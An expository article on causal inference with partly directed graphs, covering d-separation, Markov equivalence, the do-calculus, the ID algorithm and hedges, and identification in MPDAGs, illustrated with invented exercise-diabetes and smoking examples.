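# Which causal questions a partly directed causal graph can answer, and what to add when it cannot

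## Causal graphs, missing arrow directions and three kinds of question

A causal graph is a diagram whose points are variables and whose arrows run from each cause to its direct effects. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew early versions in the 1920s. Researchers in medicine, economics and the social sciences use these graphs to work out what an action would do when they have only non-experimental data. They must combine the data with assumptions about what causes what, and a graph is a compact way to state those assumptions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) observes in *Causal inference in statistics* that we cannot determine from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease.

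Researchers often know only part of a causal graph. An algorithm that learns a graph by testing which variables are independent will usually leave some edges without arrowheads, and experts who agree that two variables are linked may disagree about which one causes the other. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes causal inference as an engine that takes a query, data and a model, and determines whether the query can be computed from the data and model. A partly directed graph is an incomplete model, so whether the query can be computed depends on whether the missing directions matter for it.

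### An invented example

Suppose a survey records four yes-or-no facts about each person: whether they exercise (X), whether they are overweight (Z), whether diabetes runs in the family (W) and whether they have diabetes (Y). The numbers here are invented. Half the population is overweight, and 20 per cent of overweight people exercise, compared with 80 per cent of everyone else. Half of all people have a family history of diabetes, independently of exercise and weight. A family history raises the risk of diabetes by 0.05, and its absence lowers the risk by 0.05.

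| Exercise (X) | Overweight (Z) | Share of population | Risk of diabetes, no family history | Risk, family history | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

The graph has three arrows, X→Y, Z→Y and W→Y, and one line without a direction, X—Z. That line could plausibly point either way. Being overweight may put people off exercise, which would make it a common cause of exercise and diabetes. Or exercise may keep weight down, which would make being overweight a mediator, a step on the route from exercise to diabetes.

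### Structural models and the do operator

Behind the graph stands a structural causal model, which has four parts in the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use. There are background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables of interest; one function for each variable of interest, which computes its value from its direct causes and its background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Under the common-cause reading, these functions reproduce the table:

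- Z = 1 if U_Z < 0.5
- X = 1 if U_X < 0.8 − 0.6Z
- W = 1 if U_W < 0.5
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.15 − 0.1X + 0.3Z + 0.1W

Each U is a separate random draw between 0 and 1, and each variable is 0 when its condition fails. A person's four draws determine everything about that person. The equals sign here means assignment and works in one direction only. In Pearl's example, an equation makes a symptom depend on a disease, but ordinary algebra lets anyone rearrange it so that the disease seems to depend on the symptom. Wright added arrows to prevent that misreading.

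The graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable that appears in its function. If no path of arrows returns to its start, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Leaving out an arrow from X to Y is a stronger assumption than including it, because an arrow allows a direct effect of any size, including zero, while a missing arrow rules one out. The independence of the draws is also an assumption, and it rules out hidden common causes.

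An intervention, written do(X=1), deletes the function for X and puts the constant 1 in its place. The other functions stay as they were, because the model takes each one to be a separate mechanism that survives changes to the rest. In terms of probabilities, the common-cause DAG splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable,

P(z, x, w, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(w) P(y | x, z, w),

and do(x) removes the factor for X, leaving P(z) P(w) P(y | x, z, w). Half the population is still overweight after the intervention, so the risk of diabetes if everyone exercised is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. If nobody did, it would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. The total effect of exercise, meaning the change in Y through all causal routes together, is then −0.10.

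### Seeing, doing and imagining

Queries about such a model come at three levels. An observational query asks how variables are associated in the population as it is, such as how common diabetes is among people who exercise. From the table, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.16, compared with 0.44 among people who do not exercise. An interventional query asks what would happen under an action, such as what share of people would have diabetes if everyone exercised, written P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). A counterfactual query asks what would have happened to people whose history we already know if they had acted differently. For example, among people who do not exercise and have diabetes, what share would be free of it if they had exercised? If Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with exercise, this share is P(Y(1)=0 | X=0, Y=1).

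A bet on a coin flip shows how much the answers to second-level and third-level questions can differ. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, take the example from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling the flip correctly; you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is no better or worse than calling tails, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

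A medical example by Bareinboim and colleagues uses one fully specified model to answer questions at all three levels. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients tend to show a symptom, and doctors usually give a drug to patients who show it. Survival is 74 per cent among the treated and 32 per cent among the untreated, because so many of the treated are resistant. The drug lowers survival on average. If doctors gave it to everyone, 25 per cent of patients would survive, compared with 40 per cent if they gave it to no one. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2 per cent would have lived with the drug. Of the untreated patients who survived, about 90 per cent would have died from taking it. The doctors were therefore choosing well, even though the drug does harm on average, and neither the survival rates nor the average effect is enough to show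 this.

All of these numbers can be calculated from the functions, but researchers almost never have the functions. They have data from one level and want an answer at a higher one. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, describe each level as needing more detailed information than the one below. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this claim, showing that for almost all structural models, data from a lower level do not determine the higher levels. Researchers therefore need something besides data to answer the higher-level question, and here they use the graph.

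### Reading independences off a graph

A graph also has consequences that can be tested against data, and d-separation is used to find them. For example, a graph of three variables A, B and C might have edges between A and B and between B and C, but none between A and C.

In a chain, A→B→C, A and C are dependent because A affects C through B. They become independent once we condition on B, meaning we look only at cases with the same value of B. The same is true in a fork, A←B→C, where A and C are dependent because they share the cause B. In a collider, A→B←C, the two causes A and C start out independent and become dependent once we condition on B. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin flips. If a witness tells you that at least one came up tails, and you then learn that one is heads, the other must be tails.

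The survey has this pattern at Y. In the whole population, 50 per cent of people have a family history, whether or not they exercise. Among diabetics, about 66 per cent of those who exercise have a family history, compared with about 56 per cent of those who don't exercise. This is because someone who has diabetes despite exercising is more likely to have another cause for it.

The rule for longer paths builds on these three cases. A set S of variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S in every distribution the graph can generate. If S leaves a path open, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) states only that the variables are dependent given S in at least one distribution compatible with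 the graph.

### Why data leave some directions open

The chain, the fork and the reversed chain A←B←C all imply the same single independence, that of A and C given B, so no independence test can separate them. Verma and Pearl (1990) show in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that these graphs can also generate exactly the same distributions. Since P(a) P(b | a) = P(a, b) = P(b) P(a | b), we can convert the probabilities for a chain into probabilities for an equivalent fork. This conversion does not work for the collider.

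Their theorem extends the point to graphs of any size. Two DAGs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. An unshielded collider is one whose two causes have no edge between them. Adjacencies show up in data because some set of other variables d-separates two variables exactly when the two are not adjacent. Unshielded colliders show up because, when A and C are both adjacent to B but not to each other, every set that separates A from C leaves B out if B is a collider and includes B if it is not. A shielded collider can't be detected this way, because its two causes are adjacent and so stay dependent whatever one conditions on. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) credits the theorem to Frydenberg as well, and restates it in the terms now usual, calling the adjacencies the "skeleton"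 and the unshielded colliders "v-structures".

In the survey, the theorem fixes three arrows. Family history and exercise are not adjacent, and they are independent but become dependent given diabetes, so diabetes is an unshielded collider between them (X→Y←W). The same reasoning with overweight in place of exercise gives Z→Y←W. The edge X—Z remains undirected. Neither direction creates a cycle or a new unshielded collider, so both versions imply the same independences, and both can generate the same table. For example, the share of people who are overweight and exercise is 0.1 whether it is computed as P(Z=1) P(X=1 | Z=1) or as P(X=1) P(Z=1 | X=1).

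Family history helps determine the arrow directions here. If the survey left it out, exercise, overweight and diabetes would all be adjacent to one another, so the graph would have no unshielded triple. All six acyclic ways of directing the three edges would then be equivalent, including ones in which diabetes causes people to stop exercising.

The DAGs that share a set of independences form a Markov equivalence class. A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) represents the whole class. An edge has an arrowhead if it points the same way in every member, and is a plain line otherwise. Some arrows in a CPDAG are not part of any unshielded collider but are included because the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new unshielded collider. A small set of rules finds all of these arrows. *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* (Meek, 1995) shows how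 to add directions known from other sources and then draw every further arrow that follows. The result is a maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph (MPDAG), which represents the members of the class that are consistent with the added knowledge. DAGs and CPDAGs are special cases of MPDAGs, with all directions known in a DAG and none added in a CPDAG (Perković, 2020, *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs*). The survey's CPDAG has only one plain line, so knowing its direction would complete the DAG.

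### Faithfulness

Inferring a graph from independences in data requires the further assumption that the only independences are those implied by d-separation. D-separation itself does not guarantee this. In the mediator reading of the survey, exercise lowers the risk of diabetes by 0.10 directly and by a further 0.18 through weight, since it cuts the chance of being overweight by 0.6 and being overweight adds 0.3 to the risk. If the direct effect had instead raised the risk by exactly 0.18, the two effects would cancel and exercise and diabetes would be independent. An algorithm that removes edges between independent variables would then wrongly remove the edge from exercise to diabetes.

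Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the distribution comes from the graph, and none from effects that cancel. The usual defence is that exact cancellation requires a coincidence, and Verma and Pearl cite a proof by Spirtes and colleagues that such coincidences have probability zero under reasonable conditions. This defence covers exact cancellation in an infinite population. In a finite sample, effects that nearly cancel can cause the same problem, and Ni (2026) notes in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that guarantees for real samples often require the relevant associations to stay some distance from zero. Pearl counts faithfulness among the causal assumptions, so even a graph learned entirely from data depends on one.

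### What it means for a query to be identified

In Pearl's definition, a query Q is identified, given a set of assumptions, if for any two models M1 and M2 that satisfy the assumptions,

P(M1) = P(M2) implies Q(M1) = Q(M2),

where P(M) is the distribution of the available data under model M. If two models agree on the graph and the data, they must agree on the answer. With a partly directed graph, the two models may come from different DAGs. Perković accordingly calls an effect identifiable in an MPDAG when no two of the DAGs it represents can share an observational distribution and disagree about the effect.

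To show that a query is not identified, then, it is enough to produce two such models. The common-cause model of the survey is one. For the other, keep the functions for W and Y and replace those for exercise and weight:

- X = 1 if U_X < 0.5
- Z = 1 if U_Z < 0.8 − 0.6X

This mediator model generates exactly the same table, but setting X now changes Z as well. If everyone exercised, 20 per cent would be overweight and the risk of diabetes would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. If nobody did, 80 per cent would be overweight and the risk would be 0.44. The total effect is therefore −0.28, compared with −0.10 in the common-cause model. A survey of ten million people would not help to choose between the models, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the table they share.

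The same graph does identify other queries. The effect of family history on diabetes is 0.10 in both models, and the direction of X—Z does not affect it. So whether a graph is good enough depends on the query.

The answer also depends on which models the assumptions allow. Ni gives the example of a linear chain of three variables with normally distributed noise, whose CPDAG has no arrows. The first variable affects the last in only one of the three DAGs the CPDAG represents. If the noise in all three variables is not normally distributed, and the analyst is willing to assume so, the data determine the directions of both arrows and therefore the effect.

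### Three obstacles

An unknown arrow direction is one of several reasons a query may not be identified, but in the survey it is the only reason the total effect of exercise is not identified. The effect is −0.10 if X—Z points one way and −0.28 if it points the other. In general, when every arrow is known and there are no hidden common causes, data on all the variables identify every total effect.

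Hidden common causes are a separate problem, which remains even when every arrow between the measured variables is known. Suppose that people who care about their health both exercise more and eat less sugar, and the survey asks about neither attitude nor diet. Part of the association between exercise and diabetes is then due to something the survey didn't measure. In Pearl's simplest case, a linear model of two standardised variables X and Y, their covariance equals the effect of X on Y plus the covariance of their background factors, so the one observed number can't determine both unknowns. Graphs show a hidden common cause as a two-headed arrow between the variables it affects. When it is uncertain whether a hidden common cause exists, a partial ancestral graph (PAG) is used to represent the equivalence class.

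Some questions span two hypothetical worlds, and these can stay open even when the graph is complete and nothing is hidden. One example is what share of the people who do not exercise and have diabetes would have avoided diabetes had they exercised. If the common-cause model is right about the arrows and a single random draw, U_Y, determines both whether a person gets diabetes with exercise and whether they get it without, the share is about 23 per cent. If each person instead has two independent draws, one that counts if they exercise and another that counts if they do not, the share rises to about 62 per cent, even though every risk in the table and the result of every intervention stay the same.

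A randomised trial of exercise would get past the other two obstacles. Neither weight nor any hidden attitude affects who is assigned to exercise, so the trial measures the total effect directly. But it could not distinguish between 23 and 62 per cent. As Wang and colleagues explain, queries of this kind depend on how a person's two potential outcomes are related, and no trial observes both in the same person. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) goes further and states that experimental data cannot answer any retrospective question. That now looks too strong, because Yang and Bareinboim describe a procedure called counterfactual randomisation that can sample how people who would naturally follow one diet fare on another. They still hold that no randomised experiment can reveal the joint distribution of one person's outcomes with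 and without treatment.

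## Testing a question when every arrow is known: the do-calculus and the ID algorithm

If we know every arrow, and no hidden variable influences two measured ones, every interventional query is identified and one formula answers them all. It generalises the earlier calculation for the survey, keeping one factor for each variable that the intervention does not set, namely its probability given its direct causes, or parents:

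P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(v_i | pa_i), with the product running over every variable V_i outside X.

Here v is any combination of values that agrees with x, and all other combinations have probability zero. Summing over the remaining variables gives the distribution of Y alone. *On Identifying Causal Effects* (Tian and Shpitser, 2009) calls the formula a truncated factorisation, and *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) uses another common name, the g-formula.

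If z is a mediator in the survey, exercise has no parents, so the intervention deletes P(x) and leaves P(z | x) P(w) P(y | x, z, w). The risk if everyone exercised is therefore the same as the risk among people who exercise, 0.16. If z is a common cause, the intervention deletes P(x | z) instead, and the two risks differ.

Every factor that the formula keeps has to be estimated from data. If no overweight person in the survey exercised, the risk of diabetes for overweight people who exercise would be undefined, and no graph could supply it. Identification results therefore usually assume positivity, which means that every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

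### Adding hidden common causes

We cannot compute the truncated factorisation when some parents are hidden, because the data do not give us their factors. We can still answer only some queries.

The analyst doesn't have to list the hidden variables. We can replace a graph that contains them with its latent projection, which keeps only the measured variables. The projection has an arrow from A to B wherever a directed path from A to B passes through no other measured variable, and a two-headed arrow wherever a hidden source reaches both A and B by such paths. Shpitser notes that the same queries are identified in any two graphs with the same projection. An analyst who suspects that something unmeasured affects both exercise and diabetes can therefore draw one two-headed arrow, without deciding whether it stands for attitude, income or a group of genes.

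### The three rules

The do-calculus, published by Judea Pearl in 1995, is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain a do. If some sequence of rewrites removes every do, the query is identified, and the final expression is its formula. The letters below stand for any disjoint sets of variables, not the variables in the survey.

- **Rule 1** drops an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.
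- **Rule 2** exchanges an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z.
- **Rule 3** drops an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W. (Ancestry is judged after deleting the arrows into X.)

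A two-headed arrow counts as an arrow into both of its ends. All three conditions delete the arrows into X because X has been set, so its usual causes no longer influence it. Rule 1 is then ordinary d-separation in the remaining graph.

Rule 2 covers the cases in which observing Z = z can replace setting Z to z. Deleting the arrows out of Z removes every route by which Z affects Y. Any remaining dependence between them must come through a back-door path, which starts with an arrow into Z. If no such path is open, Y has the same distribution among people who happen to have Z = z as it would among people whose Z we set to z.

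Rule 3 makes the opposite cut, removing the arrows into Z. Z can then be connected to Y only through its effects, and if no such connection exists, setting Z is irrelevant to Y. The rule keeps the arrows into Z when Z is an ancestor of W, an exception that is easy to overlook. Suppose exercise improves fitness but has no effect on diabetes, and a health-conscious attitude that nobody measured encourages exercise and lowers the risk of diabetes. In a survey, fit people tend to exercise and so tend to be health-conscious, which means fitness predicts diabetes. In a trial where everyone exercises, fitness does not predict attitude. So P(diabetes | do(exercise), fit) differs from P(diabetes | fit), even though exercise has no effect on diabetes, and we may not drop the action. The rule blocks this step because exercise is an ancestor of fitness, so the arrow into exercise stays and the path through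 attitude remains open.

*Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, 2026) gives an alternative form that needs no such exception. It adds an indicator to the graph, with an arrow into Z, to record whether Z took its value naturally or by intervention. Rule 2 applies if Y is independent of the indicator given X, Z and W, and rule 3 applies if Y is independent of the indicator given X and W.

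*Introduction to Judea Pearl's Do-Calculus* (Tucci, 2013) gives full proofs of the rules. Rule 1 is redundant, because we can get the same result by using rule 2 to turn the observation z into do(z) and then rule 3 to drop do(z). *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) points out that rules 2 and 3 apply whenever rule 1 does, since deleting arrows can only separate more variables.

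### Back-door adjustment

The most familiar formula in causal inference takes three lines to derive. Suppose a set Z contains no descendant of X and blocks every back-door path from X to Y. Then:

1. P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)), by ordinary probability.
2. This equals Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | do(x)), by rule 2. Without the arrows out of X, only back-door paths connect X to Y, and Z blocks them.
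3. This equals Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), by rule 3. Without the arrows into X, every path from X starts with an arrow out of it. Such a path can reach a non-descendant only through a collider, which blocks it.

In the common-cause reading, overweight meets both conditions, and the formula gives the effect of −0.10 found earlier. In the mediator reading, overweight is a descendant of exercise, so step 3 fails. That reading has no back-door path, so the right adjustment set is empty and the true effect is the raw difference, −0.28. Adjusting for overweight anyway would still give −0.10.

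### The front-door formula

Back-door adjustment is unavailable when a hidden variable affects both X and Y, because nobody can adjust for something unmeasured. The effect may be identified all the same. In Pearl's standard example, smoking (X) deposits tar in the lungs (M), tar causes lung cancer (Y), and an unknown genotype affects both smoking and cancer. The graph is X→M→Y with a two-headed arrow between X and Y. It embodies two strong assumptions, that smoking causes cancer only through tar and that the genotype has no influence on tar except through smoking. The derivation uses rules 2 and 3 and then back-door adjustment:

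1. P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(x), m), by ordinary probability.
2. P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of X, the only path from X to M is X↔Y←M, and the collider Y blocks it.
3. P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m)), by rule 2. Without the arrows into X and out of M, nothing connects M to Y.
4. P(y | do(x), do(m)) = P(y | do(m)), by rule 3. Without the arrows into X and into M, nothing connects X to Y.
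5. P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′), by back-door adjustment. The only back-door path from M to Y is M←X↔Y, and X blocks it.

Putting the pieces together gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

Both x and x′ are values of the same variable. We impose the value x, while x′ ranges over the values people have without our intervention.

This example illustrates the formula with invented numbers, which are far too high for real lung cancer. Half the population smokes. Tar is present in 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers.

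| Smokes (X) | Tar (M) | Share of population | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The raw risk is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 for smokers and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26 for non-smokers, a difference of 0.38. Calculating the effect of smoking starts with the effect of tar. If everyone had tar, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, and if nobody had it, 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The risk would therefore be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54 if everyone smoked and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36 if nobody did. The total effect of smoking is 0.18, less than half the raw difference.

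The other 0.20 is how much higher the risk in the table is for smokers than for non-smokers with the same tar status. Since the graph has no route from smoking to cancer except through tar, this difference has to come from the genotype. If smoking also caused cancer in some other way, some or all of the difference would be an effect of smoking, and 0.18 would be wrong.

The position of the two-headed arrow matters just as much. Suppose the hidden variable affects tar and cancer instead of smoking and cancer. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026), in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm*, give the formula for that graph, Σ_m P(m | x) P(y | x, m), which equals P(y | x). The same table then implies an effect of 0.38. Shah, Shanmugam and Kocaoglu (2023), in *Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge*, simulated such a mistake by applying the front-door formula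 to data from a graph that needs a different one. The error in the estimated effect averaged 0.384 over 50 runs of 50,000 cases each, and chance is an unlikely explanation with samples that large.

### From rules to an algorithm

The front-door derivation is easy to check but hard to find. The goal is to remove interventions, yet step 3 has to add a new one, do(m). Tian and Shpitser write that there is no general guidance on which rule to apply at each step. The rules by themselves also cannot show that a query is not identified, because however many derivations have failed, an untried one might still work.

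The ID algorithm takes a graph and a query and, without guesswork, returns either a formula or a failure. Shpitser and Pearl describe it as a simplified version of an earlier algorithm by Jin Tian. Its central idea is to divide the variables into components, placing two variables in the same component when a path of only two-headed arrows links them. In the smoking graph, the components are {X, Y} and {M}.

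Components matter because no hidden variable reaches across them. The joint distribution is a sum, over the values of the hidden variables, of a product of factors. Each hidden variable appears in the factors of only one component, so the sum splits into separate sums, one per component. What each of these gives is the distribution of the component's variables under an intervention on everything else. In the smoking graph,

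P(x, m, y) = P(m | do(x, y)) × P(x, y | do(m)).

We can calculate both terms from the data. We first list the variables so that causes come before effects. Each component's term is then the product of the probabilities of its variables, each given everything earlier in the list. Here that gives P(m | do(x, y)) = P(m | x) and P(x, y | do(m)) = P(x) P(y | x, m).

The algorithm uses this fact repeatedly. In the version that Tian and Shpitser present, it runs as follows:

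1. Divide the whole graph into components and calculate the term for each.
2. Delete the variables that the query sets. Of the rest, keep the outcome and its remaining ancestors, and divide these into components too. Call them targets. The answer to the query is the product of the targets' terms, summed over everything except the outcome.
3. Each target lies inside one of the components from step 1. To extract its term, sum out any variable in the current set that is not an ancestor of the target within that set. If the reduced set splits into several components, keep the one that contains the target and calculate its term. Repeat until only the target is left.
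4. If the current set is larger than the target, is a single component and consists entirely of ancestors of the target, stop and report failure.

For the effect of smoking, deleting X leaves M→Y, with targets {M} and {Y}. Step 1 already gave the term for {M}. The target {Y} lies inside {X, Y}. Smoking is an ancestor of cancer in the full graph, but only through tar, which is not in this set, so the algorithm sums out X and obtains Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | x′, m). Multiplying by P(m | x) and summing over m gives the front-door formula again, this time mechanically.

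The ID algorithm, as Shpitser and Pearl state it, has seven lines and calls itself on smaller problems. Lodato and colleagues trace these calls for the front-door query, which takes six of them in two branches. For any identified query on n variables, their bound works out to at most n² + 2 calls, each of which needs only a few simple graph computations. A search through do-calculus derivations has no comparable guarantee.

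When a query sets a single variable X, you can often check by eye whether its effect is identified. The effect is identified if, in the graph containing only the outcome and its ancestors, no path of two-headed arrows leads from X to any of its children. Tian and Pearl proved this in 2002, and the test covers every single-variable case that back-door or front-door adjustment can handle. If the test fails, the effect may still be identified, and the full algorithm is needed to find out.

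### What failure looks like

Removing tar from the smoking study leaves a graph with X→Y and a two-headed arrow between X and Y. Shpitser and Pearl call this the bow arc graph, after its shape. X is now a parent of Y within the component {X, Y}, so the component cannot be reduced and the algorithm fails at once.

We can confirm that the failure is real with two models. In both, the hidden cause U is a fair coin, and people smoke exactly when U = 1.

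| Smokes (X) | Hidden cause (U) | Appears in the data | Risk, model A | Risk, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0.26 | 0.64 |

In model A the risk depends on smoking alone, and the effect of smoking is 0.38. In model B the risk depends on the hidden cause alone, and the effect of smoking is zero. Both models fit the graph, since an arrow permits an effect of zero. In both, half the people smoke, and the risk is 0.64 among smokers and 0.26 among nonsmokers. The models differ only in the last two rows, which occur only when somebody intervenes. The original smoking model, without its tar measurements, is a third model that produces the same data, and its effect is 0.18.

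The survey has the same weakness if a hidden attitude affects both exercise and diabetes. Knowing the direction of X—Z or measuring weight and family history does not help. It would help to measure the attitude, or to measure a variable that carries the whole effect of exercise, as tar does for smoking, provided the attitude does not directly affect that variable.

In larger graphs, every failure comes from a hedge, which generalises the bow arc graph. A hedge consists of two sets of variables, one inside the other, and the variables within each set are linked by paths of two-headed arrows. The outer set contains at least one of the variables being intervened on, and the inner set contains none. Within each set, every variable has a directed path to the same group of "root" variables, and the roots influence the outcome along paths that avoid the intervened variables. In the bow arc graph,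 the inner set is {Y}, the outer set is {X, Y} and the root is Y. When the algorithm fails, the set on which it got stuck and the target inside that set provide the hedge, so anyone can verify that the failure is correct.

Shpitser and Pearl prove that a hedge rules out identification by building two models that produce identical data but differ in what happens when a variable is set. In both, every hidden variable is a fair coin. In the first model, each measured variable is 1 if an odd number of its parents are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each coin affects two measured variables, so its influence reaches the roots twice and cancels, and the number of 1s among the roots is always even. The second model is the same except that variables in the inner set don't depend on parents outside it, and the number of 1s among the roots is still even. Setting a variable in the outer part breaks the cancellation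 in the first model, but the number stays even in the second. For example, if the first model has X = U and Y = 1 only when X and U differ, Y is always 0 until someone sets X, after which it is 1 half the time.

The hedge criterion was wrong as first published, and later papers repeat it. It declared a query unidentified if there was a hedge for that query or for any smaller query obtained by dropping some of the outcomes or interventions. Shpitser retracts this, crediting Ema Perković with the counterexample. The correct condition is a hedge for the query itself, and the ID algorithm was already correct.

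The counterexample shows that setting an additional variable can make a query answerable. A graph with the properties that Shpitser describes has the arrows C→A→Y and B→Y, along with hidden common causes of C and B and of C and Y. Setting B alone is not answerable. C affects Y through A, so C and Y form a target, and the algorithm gets stuck on the set {C, B, Y}. Setting both A and B cuts C off from Y. The only target is then Y, and the algorithm can sum out C from

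P(c, b, y | do(a)) = P(c) P(b | a, c) P(y | a, b, c).

That leaves B and Y with no hidden common cause, so they split into separate components, and dividing gives

P(y | do(a, b)) = Σ_c P(c) P(b, y | a, c) / Σ_c P(c) P(b | a, c).

No back-door adjustment yields this formula. Conditioning on C, or on its effect A, opens the path B↔C↔Y. The formula avoids this by averaging over C before conditioning on B.

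### Effects within a subgroup

Some queries combine an action with an observation, such as the effect of smoking on cancer within an age group. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) extends the ID algorithm to these queries. The extended algorithm uses rule 2 to turn as many of the observations as possible into interventions. It then runs ID on the joint distribution of the outcome and the remaining observations, and divides by the marginal distribution of those observations to get the conditional distribution.

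Restricting a query to a subgroup can make an unidentified effect identified, or the reverse. In the graph X→Z→Y with a hidden common cause of X and Z, the effect of X on Y is not identified. The effect among people with a given value of Z is identified, because X then makes no difference to Y, so P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | z). If Z is a collider between X and Y, conditioning on it can make an identified effect unidentified.

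### Completeness

A method is sound if every formula it returns is correct, and complete if it finds a formula whenever one exists. Pearl proved in 1995 that the do-calculus is sound and conjectured that it is also complete. For eleven years nobody knew whether an effect that the do-calculus could not derive might still be identifiable.

Shpitser and Pearl (2006), in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, proved that both the ID algorithm and the do-calculus are complete. They showed that every line of ID amounts to a sequence of do-calculus steps, so a derivation exists whenever ID succeeds. When ID fails, there is a hedge, which means that no method could have succeeded. Working independently, Huang and Valtorta (2006), in *Identifiability in Causal Bayesian Networks*, proved that Tian and Pearl's algorithm is complete and extended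 it to graphs where a hidden variable may have any number of effects. In their companion proof for the calculus, they derived the algorithm's two moves from the rules, using rule 3 to sum out a variable and rules 2 and 3 to split a set into components.

In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) concludes that these results close "the chapter of nonparametric identification of causal effects". That seems fair for a known graph and ordinary survey data, but the conclusion depends heavily on both conditions.

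"Nonparametric" means that the functions in the model may take any form. The table for the bow arc graph and the coin-flip models both rely on that freedom, and restricting the functions can make more effects identifiable. In the graph X→M→Y with a hidden common cause of M and Y, for example, ID cannot identify the effect of M on Y, because the functions can take any form. But if all the effects are linear, the effect of M on Y is the covariance of X and Y divided by the covariance of X and M, since X is associated with Y only through M. Economists call X an instrumental variable and have used this calculation for decades. A failure of ID therefore means that the graph and the data are not enough by themselves, but a further assumption might make the effect identifiable.

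Completeness also assumes that the only data available are the joint distribution of the measured variables in a single population. An experiment on some other variable in the graph may identify a query that the survey cannot. *Symmetries and Causality* (Rabel and Runge, 2026) stresses that standard models assume independent observations from the same distribution, and that ID and the do-calculus do not carry over directly to its more general setting, which includes time series and mixtures of data sets. The theorem also does not cover estimation. A formula such as the ratio above is exact for the whole population, but in a small sample its denominator may be close to zero, making the estimate useless.

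ID's strongest assumption is that the graph is correct, and its output does not show when the graph is wrong. Given either DAG for the survey, it returns a formula that is correct for that DAG. With one undirected edge, we could run the algorithm twice, once on each DAG, and compare the formulas. Chen and Mooij note that when hidden common causes are possible, this approach is infeasible in general because the number of candidate graphs can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

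## Testing a question when some edges have no direction

Without hidden common causes, an undirected edge prevents us from answering a causal question only when the DAGs that the graph allows imply different answers. In the survey, they do for the effect of exercise but not for the effect of family history. We can tell these cases apart by applying Perković's criterion to paths in the partly directed graph, without examining each DAG.

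### The criterion

The total effect of X on Y is identified in an MPDAG exactly when every proper possibly causal path from X to Y starts with a directed edge. X and Y may each be a set of variables. If there is no proper possibly causal path from X to Y, the condition holds and the effect is zero.

A path is possibly causal if no known arrow between any two of its variables, on the path or off it, points back towards the start. Suppose the survey had left out family history, so that undirected edges joined exercise (X), overweight (Z) and diabetes (Y), and we then learned from another source that exercise affects diabetes. Diabetes then cannot affect exercise through weight, even though the path Y—Z—X has no arrows on it, because Y→Z→X would form a cycle with X→Y.

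Perković, Kalisch and Maathuis (2017), in *Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge*, introduced this definition because such cases arise once someone adds known directions to a CPDAG. In a plain CPDAG, checking the arrows on the path is enough. They also show that any possibly causal path can be shortened to one where only the path's own edges need checking. A simple search can therefore find everything that X might affect without checking every pair of variables on every path, in time proportional to the number of variables plus the number of edges.

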